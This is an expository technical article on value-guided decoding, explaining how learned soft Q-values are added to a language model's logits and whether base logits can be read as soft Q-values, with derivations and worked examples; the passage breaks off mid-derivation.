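# Value-guided decoding: adding learned token values to a language model's logits, and what it shows about reading those logits as soft Q-values

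## What value-guided decoding is

Value-guided decoding steers a language model as it generates text, without changing the model's weights. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a separately trained network predicts how well the finished text will score on a chosen measure if that token comes next. The method makes tokens with good predicted scores more likely and tokens with poor ones less likely, then samples the next token from the adjusted probabilities. The measure can be politeness, safety, the correctness of a mathematical answer, or anything else that a program or a trained grader can score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, classify the method as inference-time alignment, a family of techniques that leave a model frozen and act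 only on its output.

### Generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model reads a prefix, meaning the prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists, and computes one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

π_ref(a | s) = exp(ℓ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(ℓ(s, b))

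Here s is the prefix, a is a candidate token, ℓ(s, a) is its logit, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and π_ref is the frozen model, also called the base model. A sampler draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits at a given prefix. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The log-probability log π_ref(a | s) differs from the logit by a constant that is the same for every token at a given prefix, so it can replace the logit in any formula that ends with a softmax.

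We can describe text generation in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions for reward. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definitions, in which the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the policy (the rule that assigns probabilities to actions) is the language model. The next state is the old prefix with the new token attached. Only the choice of token is random, which makes text generation a much simpler decision process than, say, driving a robot over uneven ground.

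The reward usually comes at the end of the response. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives every token a reward of zero except the end marker, which receives the score r of the complete response. In mathematics, r might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In conversation, r is typically the output of a reward model, a network trained to imitate human preferences between responses.

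### Value, soft value and distance from the base model

An end-of-text reward gives no direct help in choosing the fifth word. A value function fills the gap by prediction. The expected value of a prefix under the base model is the average final reward when the base model writes the rest:

V(s) = average of r over the base model's completions of s

The Q-value of a token, Q(s, a), is the same average taken after that token is added to the prefix. Since appending a token always leads to the same new prefix, and no reward arrives along the way, Q(s, a) equals V(s followed by a). When the reward is 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", the expected value is the probability that the base model will finish safely from here. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way.

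*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes values, which predict how an incomplete solution will turn out, from rewards, which depend only on the steps already written. Yang and Klein (2021) give an example of a value's effect in *FUDGE*, where they steered a model towards the topic of space using a list of on-topic words as the target. The system produced the phrase "mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on the list, because a mysterious ship leads easily to a sentence that mentions Earth. A scorer that checked only the words so far would have given the phrase no credit.

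There is a second kind of value, and much of the later argument turns on it. The soft value replaces the plain average with an average that gives extra weight to high rewards:

V_soft(s) = η · log( average of exp(r/η) over the base model's completions of s )

The soft Q-value is the soft value of a prefix plus a next token. The temperature η, a positive number, sets how strongly high-reward completions dominate the soft value. Suppose that half of the completions from some prefix receive a reward of 1 and the other half receive 0, so the expected reward is 0.5. At η = 0.2 the soft value is about 0.86, and at η = 5 it is about 0.52, close to the expected reward. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that the soft value is the highest expected reward any steered policy could achieve from this point, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the base model. In the example at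 η = 0.2, the best policy has an expected reward of about 0.99 and a penalty of about 0.13.

That penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a steered policy π at a single prefix it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a | s) · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and becomes large when π puts much probability on tokens that are unlikely under the base model. It is useful because the grammar, factual knowledge and coherence of the text come from the base model, while the value network is trained only to predict reward. A policy that follows the value network too far tends to lose these qualities or to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

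### The decoding rule

Value-guided decoding samples each token in proportion to its base probability times an exponential factor:

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a)/η )

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the decoder adds Q(s, a)/η to log π_ref(a | s) and applies the softmax. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, at any one prefix, this formula gives the unique policy with the best trade-off between expected Q-value and η times the KL divergence. A small η penalizes divergence less, which makes the guidance stronger. Many papers write the rule with a guidance strength λ or β in place of 1/η, so a large λ or β corresponds to a small η.

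For example, suppose a model is answering a customer's complaint and has so far written "We". The reward is a politeness rating between 0 and 1, only three continuations have nonzero probability, and η = 0.2.

| Next token | Base probability | Q-value | log π_ref | Q/η | Sum | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | 0.70 | 0.2 | −0.36 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| will | 0.25 | 0.6 | −1.39 | 3.0 | 1.61 | 0.44 |
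| apologise | 0.05 | 0.9 | −3.00 | 4.5 | 1.50 | 0.39 |

The base model's most likely token falls from 0.70 to 0.17. "Apologise" has the highest value but still isn't the most likely, because the base model gave it a probability of only 0.05. The expected rating rises from 0.34 to 0.65, and the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.82 (in natural-log units). With η = 1 the guidance would be mild, giving probabilities of about 0.60, 0.32 and 0.09. With η = 0.05 the probability of "apologise" would be about 0.99. As with logits, only the differences between Q-values matter, so raising all three by 0.1 would not change the last column.

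The rule acts on one token at a time, but the aim usually concerns the whole response. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) express that aim as a target distribution, in which each complete response y to a prompt x has probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/η). Sampling token by token reproduces this target exactly if the added term is the exact soft Q-value, but generally does not if the term is the expected value. Computing the exact soft value would require averaging over every possible continuation, so every practical system uses an estimate.

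Instead of weighting tokens by an exponential of their value, Einbinder and colleagues delete every token whose value falls below a threshold and leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5 in the example above, "cannot" would disappear, and "will" and "apologise" would have probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, the same five-to-one ratio as before. They chose this method partly because an exponential magnifies errors in the estimated value, whereas a threshold is unaffected by any error that does not move a token across it. Hu and colleagues keep the exponential but apply it only at some positions, mainly those where the base model spreads its probability over many candidates.

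### Computing the added term, token by token or block by block

The rule requires a Q-value at every step for each token in the vocabulary, which holds tens of thousands of tokens. Zhou and colleagues describe two designs for the value network. The Q-type processes the prefix once and outputs a vector of Q-values, one per token, just as the base model outputs its logits. The V-type processes the prefix with one candidate token appended and outputs a single number. The V-type has a simpler function to learn, since its output does not depend on the size of the vocabulary, but it must run once per candidate.

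For that reason, systems of the V-type score only a short list. Yang and Klein considered the 200 tokens that the base model rated most likely and dropped the rest. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, also score only the top candidates, but they keep the other tokens and assign each the average value of the scored ones. Both shortcuts limit what guidance can do, because a token that the base model ranks low never receives its own value, even if it would lead to an excellent response.

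These designs are all forms of tokenwise guidance, in which the decoder reweights every next token. Blockwise guidance, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced, selects among blocks of M tokens instead. The base model samples K separate blocks from its unadjusted probabilities. The value network scores the K extended prefixes, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest value and repeats from there. If M covers the entire response, this is the same as generating K complete responses and picking the one with the highest value.

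The number of candidates, K, controls the strength of blockwise guidance, which has no explicit η. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence for each block by log K − (K − 1)/K, or about 0.64 when K = 4. Blockwise guidance needs only samples from the base model, whereas tokenwise guidance adds a number to the model's log-probabilities and so depends on their exact size. A good result with blocks is therefore evidence about the value network and the quality of the base model's samples, but only weak evidence about what the logits mean.

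### How it differs from fine-tuning and from best-of-N

The standard way to make a model better behaved is to fine-tune it, which changes its weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training algorithm adjusts the model to maximise a reward minus a KL penalty. This is the same kind of trade-off that underlies the decoding rule, and in the ideal case both methods would sample from the same target distribution. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as doing the inference during training instead of repeating it for every input. A fine-tuned model therefore runs at its ordinary speed, while a guided model has to run a second network as it generates text.

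With value-guided decoding, an operator can change the model's behavior at the time of use, without the additional training run that fine-tuning would require. The operator can adjust the strength of the guidance by changing η, or add a second value function for a second goal. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, subtract a weighted harm score from a helpfulness score and pass the result to an existing decoder. Han and colleagues point out that the method needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights, so it can work on a commercial model whose owner exposes those probabilities. Yang and Klein add that an operator can replace the base model with a larger one, as long as both divide text into the same tokens.

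Best-of-N sampling also leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The base model writes N complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Because the reward model scores only complete responses, the method needs no value function and avoids the errors of predicting a reward from partial text. Its weakness is the compute it requires. Han and colleagues calculate that tokenwise guidance with k candidates takes one pass of the base model plus k passes of the value network per token, whereas best-of-N takes N passes of both the base model and the reward model. If the value network and the reward model are each one tenth the size of the base model, guidance with 20 candidates would triple the compute of plain generation, and best-of-128 would multiply it by about 140. The user must also wait for all N responses to finish before seeing any text.

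Rohatgi and colleagues show how large the gap can become in principle by comparing two exact methods of sampling from the target distribution. The first draws whole responses and rejects the unsuitable ones. It can need on the order of 2^H attempts for a response of H tokens, or about 10^15 complete responses at 50 tokens, even when no single token's probability has to rise by more than a factor of two. The second uses a perfect value function to accept or reject each token as it is drawn, and needs only a modest number of attempts per token. However, a perfect value function is usually infeasible to compute.

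### Where the idea came from

In *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) scored each candidate token by its log-probability plus a weight times Q, where Q was a network's prediction of some property of the finished sequence. They wanted decoders that could aim for properties visible only at the end, such as length or a translation-quality score. Ordinary search could not do this. When forced to produce a 20-token reply to a line of film dialogue, it generated "come on let's go" and then repeated "go" to fill the remaining space. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is an actor, which proposes actions, and the Q network is a critic, which evaluates them. The critic's scores are normally used to retrain the actor, but Li and colleagues left the actor unchanged and used the scores to choose tokens during decoding.

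Four years later, Yang and Klein introduced a probabilistic version of the idea. For each candidate token, their classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality, and the decoder multiplies the token's base probability by that estimate, with no exponential and no η. By Bayes' rule, the product, once normalised, is the probability of the token given that the text will end up formal. If the Q-values in the complaint example were probabilities of a polite ending, the new probabilities would be 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13, a smaller shift than the exponential rule produced.

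Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, brought the method fully into reinforcement learning. Their system, ILQL, adds a multiple of Q(s, a) − V(s) to the logits of a model trained by ordinary imitation of text. V(s) is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. Li and colleagues and Yang and Klein had predicted how texts typically end. The main new idea in ILQL was to try to predict how well a text could end given better choices later on. In an example from Snell and colleagues, film reviews that open with "The movie wasn't" are usually complaints, but the most enthusiastic reviews of all also open that way. A forecast of the typical ending would steer the model away from those words and so miss the best reviews. Mudgal and colleagues, whose work first circulated in 2023, then derived the exponential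 rule from an explicit objective with a KL penalty, gave the name "prefix scorer" to the network that estimates the value of partial responses, and showed that a version of Yang and Klein's training procedure fits their framework.

### Probabilities or values?

Multiplying the logarithmic form of the rule by η gives each token the score η · log π_ref(a | s) + Q(s, a). The second term is a forecast of reward. The first term is open to interpretation, and the formula works the same way under both main interpretations.

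On the modest interpretation, the base model estimates only which continuations are common, given its training data. Guidance then resembles updating a prior in statistics. The base model measures how plausible a continuation is, the value network measures how desirable it is, and only the value network's scores concern outcomes. Yang and Klein's use of Bayes' rule fits this interpretation, as does Dai and Du's treatment of such combinations as sums of energies (an energy is a score that is low for favoured configurations). Dai and Du caution that such a sum works well only if its components are accurate and correctly scaled relative to one another.

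The more ambitious interpretation comes from *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which showed that the logits of any language model are the optimal soft Q-values for some token-level reward. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) established a related one-to-one correspondence between next-token models and models that score whole sequences. If these results describe trained models in a meaningful way, then the base logits already contain some information about how each continuation will turn out, and value-guided decoding corrects existing values. But the theorem in *From r to Q* holds for every set of logits, including those of an untrained network, and the paper notes that the resulting reward may be badly behaved. The existence of such a reward therefore doesn't by itself show that the logits are useful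 as values, rather than just as probabilities to be reweighted. That depends on how guidance behaves: which added term gives the correct sum, how errors in that term spread, and whether the base logits can serve even partly as a value function on their own.

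## Proofs that base logits can be read as soft Q-values

Reading base logits as soft Q-values depends on a reward for which the base model's probabilities are already optimal. Anyone with the logits can compute this reward with one subtraction per token. The construction comes from a branch of reinforcement learning that gives a policy a bonus for being unpredictable.

### Reward plus entropy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy usually takes the single best action every time. A language model spreads its probability over many tokens, and no ordinary reward makes one particular spread the unique optimum. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning removes this difficulty by rewarding randomness as well. The entropy of a policy at a prefix is

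H(π) = −Σ_a π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

The entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same token, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The best policy now maximises the expected total, over all positions in the text, of the token's reward r(s, a) plus η times the entropy.

For a single choice, the solution is the softmax of the scores divided by η, and the best attainable total is η · log Σ_a exp(score(a)/η). This total, the log-sum-exp, is a smoothed version of the maximum. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0 and η = 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the expected score is 0.73. Adding the entropy bonus of 0.58 gives a total of 1.31, which equals log(e + 1). At η = 0.1, the total is almost exactly 1, the maximum score.

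In a longer text, the score of a token must include the value of the prefix to which it leads. Writing s′ for the prefix s followed by the token a, we have

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = η · log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/η)

with V equal to zero once the text has ended. Together these lines form the soft Bellman equation. One solves it backwards, starting with the last token, and the optimal policy is π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/η). This is a softmax over Q-values, just as a language model's probabilities are a softmax over logits.

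The soft Q-value that a decoder adds to the logits differs slightly from the one in the soft Bellman equation. The decoder's Q-value averages over the base model's completions, because it includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The Q-value in the Bellman equation counts all tokens equally, because it includes a bonus for entropy. The additive identity, derived later, connects the two.

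### From token scores to token rewards

Blondel and colleagues set η to 1 and prove a two-way mapping between token scores q and token rewards r. To go from rewards to scores, one solves the soft Bellman equation. To go from scores to rewards, one rearranges it:

r(s, a) = q(s, a) − log Σ_b exp(q(s′, b))

The implied reward of a token is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next position. The end marker has no next position, so its reward is its logit. Computing these rewards takes work proportional to the length of the text. Computing logits from rewards is intractable, because it requires a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

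The mapping also connects two kinds of model. A next-token model multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens. An energy-based model gives each complete response a single score and applies one enormous softmax to all complete responses. Under the next-token model, the log-probability of a response is the sum of q(s, a) − V(s) over its tokens. If we replace each q(s, a) by r(s, a) + V(s′), every V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the one for the prompt x. What remains is

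log π(y | x) = (total of r over the tokens of y) − V(x)

The probability of a complete response y is therefore proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is the energy-based form. Blondel and colleagues conclude that a next-token model can look ahead, since its scores can include the value of everything that might follow.

Their claim is about what the models can represent. The proof treats q as a table with a separate entry for each prefix and token, so it doesn't account for how hard the entries are for a network to learn. They point out that q must represent the immediate reward and also summarise all possible futures, using only the text so far. For imperfect scores, they prove that the KL divergence between the two models is at most 2T times the largest error in any score, where T is the maximum response length. They also trained both kinds of model on synthetic languages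 small enough for exact calculation. The two reached the same loss, and the mapping converted the scores of one into those of the other.

The theorem bears on a dispute about planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that next-token training is inherently short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues reply that the optimal next-token predictor takes the future into account, so failures to plan must come from training that falls short of that optimum. Both sides can accept the theorem and still disagree about how far real training falls short.

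### The reward inside the KL penalty

The same mathematics explains why the base model's log-probabilities behave like a reward during guidance. The KL penalty averages log π − log π_ref under the guided policy π, and the average of −log π is the entropy. Hence, for complete responses,

expected R − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = expected (R + η · log π_ref) + η · H(π)

The left side is the usual objective of fine-tuning and of value-guided decoding. The right side is an entropy-regularised problem with reward R + η · log π_ref and no KL penalty. Blondel and colleagues state this result with η = 1. Penalising departures from the base model is therefore equivalent to rewarding text that the base model makes likely and adding a bonus for randomness. The temperature η determines how much R is needed to offset a fall in the base model's log-probability. At η = 0.5, one unit of R offsets a fall of 2, which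 means a response about 7.4 times less likely under the base model.

### Deriving the additive identity

Let r₀ be the base model's implied reward, and let q₀(s, a) = η · ℓ(s, a) be its logits rescaled to temperature η. By construction, q₀ satisfies the soft Bellman equation for r₀:

(1) q₀(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + V₀(s′)

Now add a new reward r, for politeness or correctness, say. Let Q̂ and V̂ be the soft values for the sum of the two rewards:

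(2) Q̂(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r(s, a) + V̂(s′)

Define G as the difference Q̂ − q₀, the amount by which the new reward changes each score. Subtracting line 1 from line 2 gives

(3) G(s, a) = r(s, a) + V̂(s′) − V₀(s′)

The implied reward r₀ has cancelled. Each of the remaining V terms is a log-sum-exp, and the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio:

(4) V̂(s′) − V₀(s′) = η · log [ Σ_b exp((q₀(s′, b) + G(s′, b))/η) / Σ_b exp(q₀(s′, b)/η) ]

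Dividing exp(q₀(s′, b)/η) by the sum in the denominator gives the base probability of token b. Line 4 therefore simplifies, and line 3 becomes

(5) G(s, a) = r(s, a) + η · log Σ_b π_ref(b | s′) · exp(G(s′, b)/η)

Only the base probabilities and the new reward appear in this equation. At the end marker, G equals r. Working backwards from there, if all the new reward arrives at the end, G(s, a) is η times the log of the average of exp(reward/η) over the base model's completions. That is the soft Q-value relative to the base model, the quantity that an ideal decoder adds. So we have

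(6) Q̂(s, a) = q₀(s, a) + G(s, a)

and, after a softmax at temperature η,

(7) π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(G(s, a)/η)

Line 7 is the rule for value-guided decoding. Line 6 is the additive identity, which defines exactly what "a correction to existing Q-values" means. Blondel and colleagues derive the same recursion at temperature 1 and call G the residual logits.

### A two-token example

Suppose every response has exactly two tokens, each either A or B. The base model picks A as the first token with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, then picks A or B as the second with equal probability. The new reward is 1 for the response "BA" and 0 for the others, and η = 0.5.

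Consider the token rule first. After an initial A, no completion earns anything, so G(A) = 0. After an initial B, half of the completions earn 1, so

G(B) = 0.5 · log(0.5 · e² + 0.5 · 1) ≈ 0.717

The rule multiplies B's base probability of 0.2 by exp(0.717/0.5), or about 4.19, which gives B a weight of 0.839. A's weight stays at 0.8, so after normalizing, the probability of starting with B rises from 0.2 to about 0.51.

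Reweighting complete responses gives the same answer by a different route:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward/η) | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.244 |
| AB | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.244 |
| BA | 0.10 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.451 |
| BB | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.061 |

The two responses that begin with B have a combined probability of 0.451 + 0.061, again about 0.51. The rule is also correct for the second token. After B, it raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.88, and 0.51 times 0.88 is the 0.45 in the table.

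In terms of Q-values, the base scores η · log π_ref are −0.112 for A and −0.805 for B. Adding G raises B to −0.088, slightly above A. The base scores and G are in the same units, and their sum is the exact soft Q-value for the combined reward.

### The same result in robotics

Li, Tang and colleagues (2023) had already carried out this subtraction for robots and vehicles in *Residual Q-Learning*. They started from a policy that copies expert demonstrations. The experts' exact reward is unknown, but an engineer may want the policy to keep its expert style while meeting a new requirement, such as staying in the right-hand lane. Their method learns the difference between the new Q-function and the old one, and the unknown reward cancels just as r₀ does in line 3. The derivation also covers random transitions, where an action can lead to several states, because the same average over next states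 appears in both Bellman equations.

Their experiments used four simulated tasks for which they knew the first reward, so they could also train a comparison policy directly on both rewards. In a highway simulation, the original policy had an average lane position of 0.46, on a scale from 0 for the leftmost lane to 1 for the rightmost. After the researchers added a reward for keeping right, the residual method moved the average to 0.97, the same as the comparison policy's, and left the success rate at 97%.

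Agreement was weaker where actions were continuous. In a parking task, the residual policy stayed within the slot boundaries in 96% of attempts, against 74% for the comparison policy, though the two would have matched if solved exactly. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to approximation errors in the networks. A poor starting policy also limited the results. When the method started from an imitation policy that parked successfully only 71% of the time, the customised policy succeeded 84% of the time and stayed within the boundaries in 66% of attempts.

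On the parking task, a shortcut computed soft Q-values for the new reward alone, without reference to the original policy, and then added them to that policy's log-probabilities. The resulting policy parked less reliably than the original and still crossed the boundaries more often than the residual policy. The correction has to account for what the original policy will do later.

Later work in robotics also used this result. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) applies it to planning in continuous control, treating the original policy's log-probability as one part of the reward. *MEReQ* (2024) addresses the case in which the new reward is also unknown, and infers it from human interventions.

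The experiments of Li, Tang and colleagues are good evidence that the arithmetic works with learned networks. But their starting policies were either trained on a known reward or imitated a policy that was, so the combined policy had a real first reward to preserve. A model that has only learned to predict text was not trained in either of these ways.

### What the identity requires

The base model must give every token a probability above zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no finite correction could restore a missing token. A softmax over finite logits always meets this requirement, but a decoder that keeps only the top few tokens violates it by setting the probability of the rest to zero.

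The token rule matches the reweighting of whole responses only if transitions are deterministic. If an agent can buy a lottery ticket, for example, reweighting complete histories by reward would make winning histories more likely, even though no policy can influence the draw. Ordinary text generation involves no such draw, but the problem arises if the "response" includes a user's replies or a search engine's output. The correction in residual Q-learning is still valid in that case, but it no longer equals the log of an average over completions.

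The added term must be the exact soft value. In the example, using the expected value after an initial B, which is 0.5, would give B a probability of only 0.40.

The temperatures must also match. If a policy is optimal for some reward at temperature α, it is also optimal for twice that reward at 2α, so the reward's scale cannot be recovered from the policy's probabilities. Li, Tang and colleagues deal with this by combining the unknown temperature and the weight on the first reward into a single number that the engineer tunes. Standard value-guided decoding sets that number equal to η. If it were twice η, the example's first-token probabilities would become 0.94 and 0.06 even with no new reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) proves that residual Q-learning and KL-regularised training coincide when the temperatures match and the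 original policy has full support.

In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add the condition that the original policy must be optimal for the first reward, and note that such conditions fail in practice. But the condition always holds for the implied reward, because that reward is constructed to satisfy it. The condition is demanding only when the first reward is for something specific, such as safe driving or truthful answers.

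Finally, the probabilities leave one number per prefix undetermined. In the example, adding 3 to both logits that follow an initial B doesn't change the second-token probabilities. But at η = 0.5, it lowers the implied reward for the initial B by 1.5 and raises the implied reward for whichever token comes second by 1.5. The total for any complete response stays the same, and so does the correction G. A shift in the logits at the prompt would instead change every response's total by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues identify this freedom to shift the logits with reward shaping, a standard technique that moves reward between steps without changing the optimal policy.

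### How preference training fixes the reward

*From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, is mainly about models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses, one of which a person preferred, and needs no separate reward model. The paper's theorem about arbitrary logits is a step towards explaining what DPO does to a model. The paper then covers how to fine-tune a model so that its implied reward agrees with human preferences.

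Their derivation writes the total reward of a response in terms of the trained policy π:

total reward = V(prompt) + Σ η · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

Two responses to the same prompt share V(prompt), so it cancels when we compare them. DPO then adjusts π until the difference between the two sums predicts which response people prefer. Here the implied reward depends on something outside the model, the recorded choices of human judges.

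One piece of evidence that the token-level reading is useful comes from a test on a correct summary of a post about a job offer. Two errors were added to the summary, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. A DPO model's token rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere, although the model was trained only on judgments of whole summaries. This is a qualitative result on a few examples.

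They also tried beam search, which extends several likely partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. If a DPO model's log-probabilities already include future reward, searching for likely text is also searching for high reward. With five beams, win rates against reference summaries rose by 10–15% on 256 test prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, which they interpret as a sign of over-optimising an imperfect reward. The gain is consistent with their theory, but it could also mean that more probable summaries tend to be better.

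Preference training explains only the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to its reference model's. The logarithm of that ratio can serve as the added term in value-guided decoding, and Rafailov and colleagues show that an existing method, proxy tuning, uses it this way. Proxy tuning takes the ratio of a small model's probabilities after fine-tuning to its probabilities before, and applies it to a larger base model. The larger model's own logits enter the formula unchanged, and the preference data gives no information about what reward, if any, they represent.

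### Why the identity cannot show that a model has goals

The derivation doesn't depend on how the base model acquired its logits, so it applies equally to a table of letter frequencies or a loaded die. If a die lands on six half the time, its distribution is the optimal policy for a game where the reward for each face is its log-probability (log 0.5 for a six) plus a bonus for entropy, even though the die has no preference for sixes.

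The circularity is easiest to see when the log-probabilities serve as the scores and η = 1. Their exponentials sum to 1 at each prefix, so every V is zero and the implied reward of a token is its log-probability. Other choices of logits redistribute the reward among tokens, but the total for a complete response still equals its log-probability plus a constant for the prompt. The claim that the base model maximises implied reward plus entropy therefore means only that it samples from its own distribution.

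The same freedom complicates the claim that logits contain forecasts. The future-value part of each score is zero if the scores are log-probabilities, but the same model appears to have large future values with a different offset at each prefix. The guided model in the two-token example starts with B about half the time. Someone who knows that "BA" earns a reward can correctly attribute the high probability of B to what may follow it. Without that knowledge, the final probabilities are not enough to distinguish this model from one trained on texts in which B is a common first letter.

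Value-guided decoding with an exact soft value reaches its target distribution whatever the base logits are, so its success alone is not evidence that the base model has goals.

### Claims that would have content

A stronger version of the soft Q prior reading has to rule out some possible models, and one way to do that is to claim that the implied reward is simple. A reward with a free number for every prefix and token can reproduce any model, but a reward that depends only on, say, the accuracy and clarity of the finished answer cannot. If such a reward predicted a model's token probabilities across many prompts, that would be a substantial discovery. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they extend their analysis to language models, namely that an implicit human reward lies behind the base model's behavior. This is a reasonable starting point because people write with purposes,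 but a corpus mixes the purposes of millions of writers, and it is not obvious that any single reward summarises them.

Another candidate is that the implied reward transfers, meaning that maximizing it still produces sensible behavior when circumstances change. Pronovost and colleagues give a small example from a simulated lunar lander. A supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid these stops, with an entropy bonus, learned to stay away from the ground. When the training also kept the policy close to an imperfect earlier one, it learned to land. They prove that, as the weight on staying close to the earlier policy shrinks towards zero, the method maximizes that policy's log-probability, plus entropy, among behaviors that never trigger a stop. The log-probability was a useful reward here because the earlier policy already contained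 information about landing. The theorem would also hold for an earlier policy without that information, but its log-probability would not help the lander.

The values might also rank actions correctly by their consequences. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) rely on this in Q2RL, a system that extracts a Q-function from a robot policy trained to copy demonstrations. During further training, the robot compares the copied action with a newly learned one and executes whichever has the higher Q-value. It learned manipulation tasks involving physical contact in one to two hours of practice. For language models, the corresponding claim is that base logits predict measured outcomes such as correctness. Researchers can test this by using the logits alone as values. Such tests should pay particular attention to the offset at each prefix, because next-token training does not constrain it. Any reliable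 relation between the log-sum-exp of the raw logits and the quality of the eventual answer would therefore be an empirical finding that does not follow from any theorem.

A claim about how a network computes its logits is stronger still. The network might represent where a text is heading and use that to choose the next token, or it might reach the same probabilities through local patterns learned from its training data. Both kinds of network would have the same implied rewards, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network or from its behavior on inputs unlike its training data.

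## Which value function the formula requires

The decoding rule multiplies each token's base probability by exp(Q/η) but does not specify which Q-value to use. The additive identity requires the soft Q-value. Two well-known systems, Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al.) and Value Augmented Sampling (Han et al.), instead use the expected value under the base model. Both quantities summarise the same rewards from the same completions and nearly agree when guidance is mild, but when guidance is strong, using the expected value can reverse which token the decoder favours.

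Using the soft value multiplies a token's probability by the arithmetic mean of exp(r/η) over the base model's completions, while using the expected value multiplies it by the geometric mean of the same numbers. The geometric mean is never larger, and it is much smaller when a few completions are far better than the rest.

One reward that Mudgal and colleagues suggest is the log-probability that a response is safe. Suppose η = 1 and, after some token, half of the completions have a safety probability of 0.99 and half have 0.01. The soft value multiplies the token's probability by 0.5, which is the overall chance of a safe ending, while the expected value multiplies it by about 0.10. For this kind of reward, the soft rule is the same as the Bayes' rule method of Yang and Klein. *Posterior Inference and Soft Value Guidance in Sequential Models* (2025) describes the soft value as a log-likelihood,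 the log of the chance that the base model's continuation will meet the target.

### The objective behind controlled decoding

Theorem 2.1 of Mudgal and colleagues concerns a single prefix s. Up to a constant and a rescaling, the policy there should maximise

J(π) = Σ_a π(a | s) · Q(s, a) − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where Q(s, a) is the average reward if the base model writes everything after token a. The proof takes one step. Let π_new be the reweighted distribution, proportional to π_ref · exp(Q/η), and let Z be the sum that normalises it. Substituting these into J gives

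J(π) = η · log Z − η · KL(π ‖ π_new)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π_new. So the rule is the unique optimum.

This argument works for any function Q, so what the objective optimizes depends on the choice of Q. Here Q assumes that guidance stops after one token, and the KL term covers only the current prefix. The theorem therefore identifies the best way to steer one token when the base model generates the rest, whereas a real decoder steers the later tokens too.

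The sequence-level objective is the expected reward of the complete response, minus η times the KL divergence summed over every prefix. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) shows how to split the maximisation of this objective into single-token problems. If all later choices are optimal, the best choice now maximises an expression with the same form as J, but with the soft Q-value as Q. The policy formula is therefore the same except for that value.

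Mudgal and colleagues call their formulation more restrictive than the sequence-level one used for fine-tuning. They also note that measuring results by sequence-level KL favours the fine-tuned models in their comparisons.

### A soft value without recursion

The soft value seems harder to obtain, because it describes what an optimally steered model would achieve and no such model exists yet. Zhou and colleagues use a known result that removes the difficulty. A KL penalty leaves the first line of the soft Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), as it was for an entropy bonus. In the second line, it weights each token by its base probability:

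V(s) = η · log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/η)

Dividing this by η, exponentiating it and substituting for Q gives

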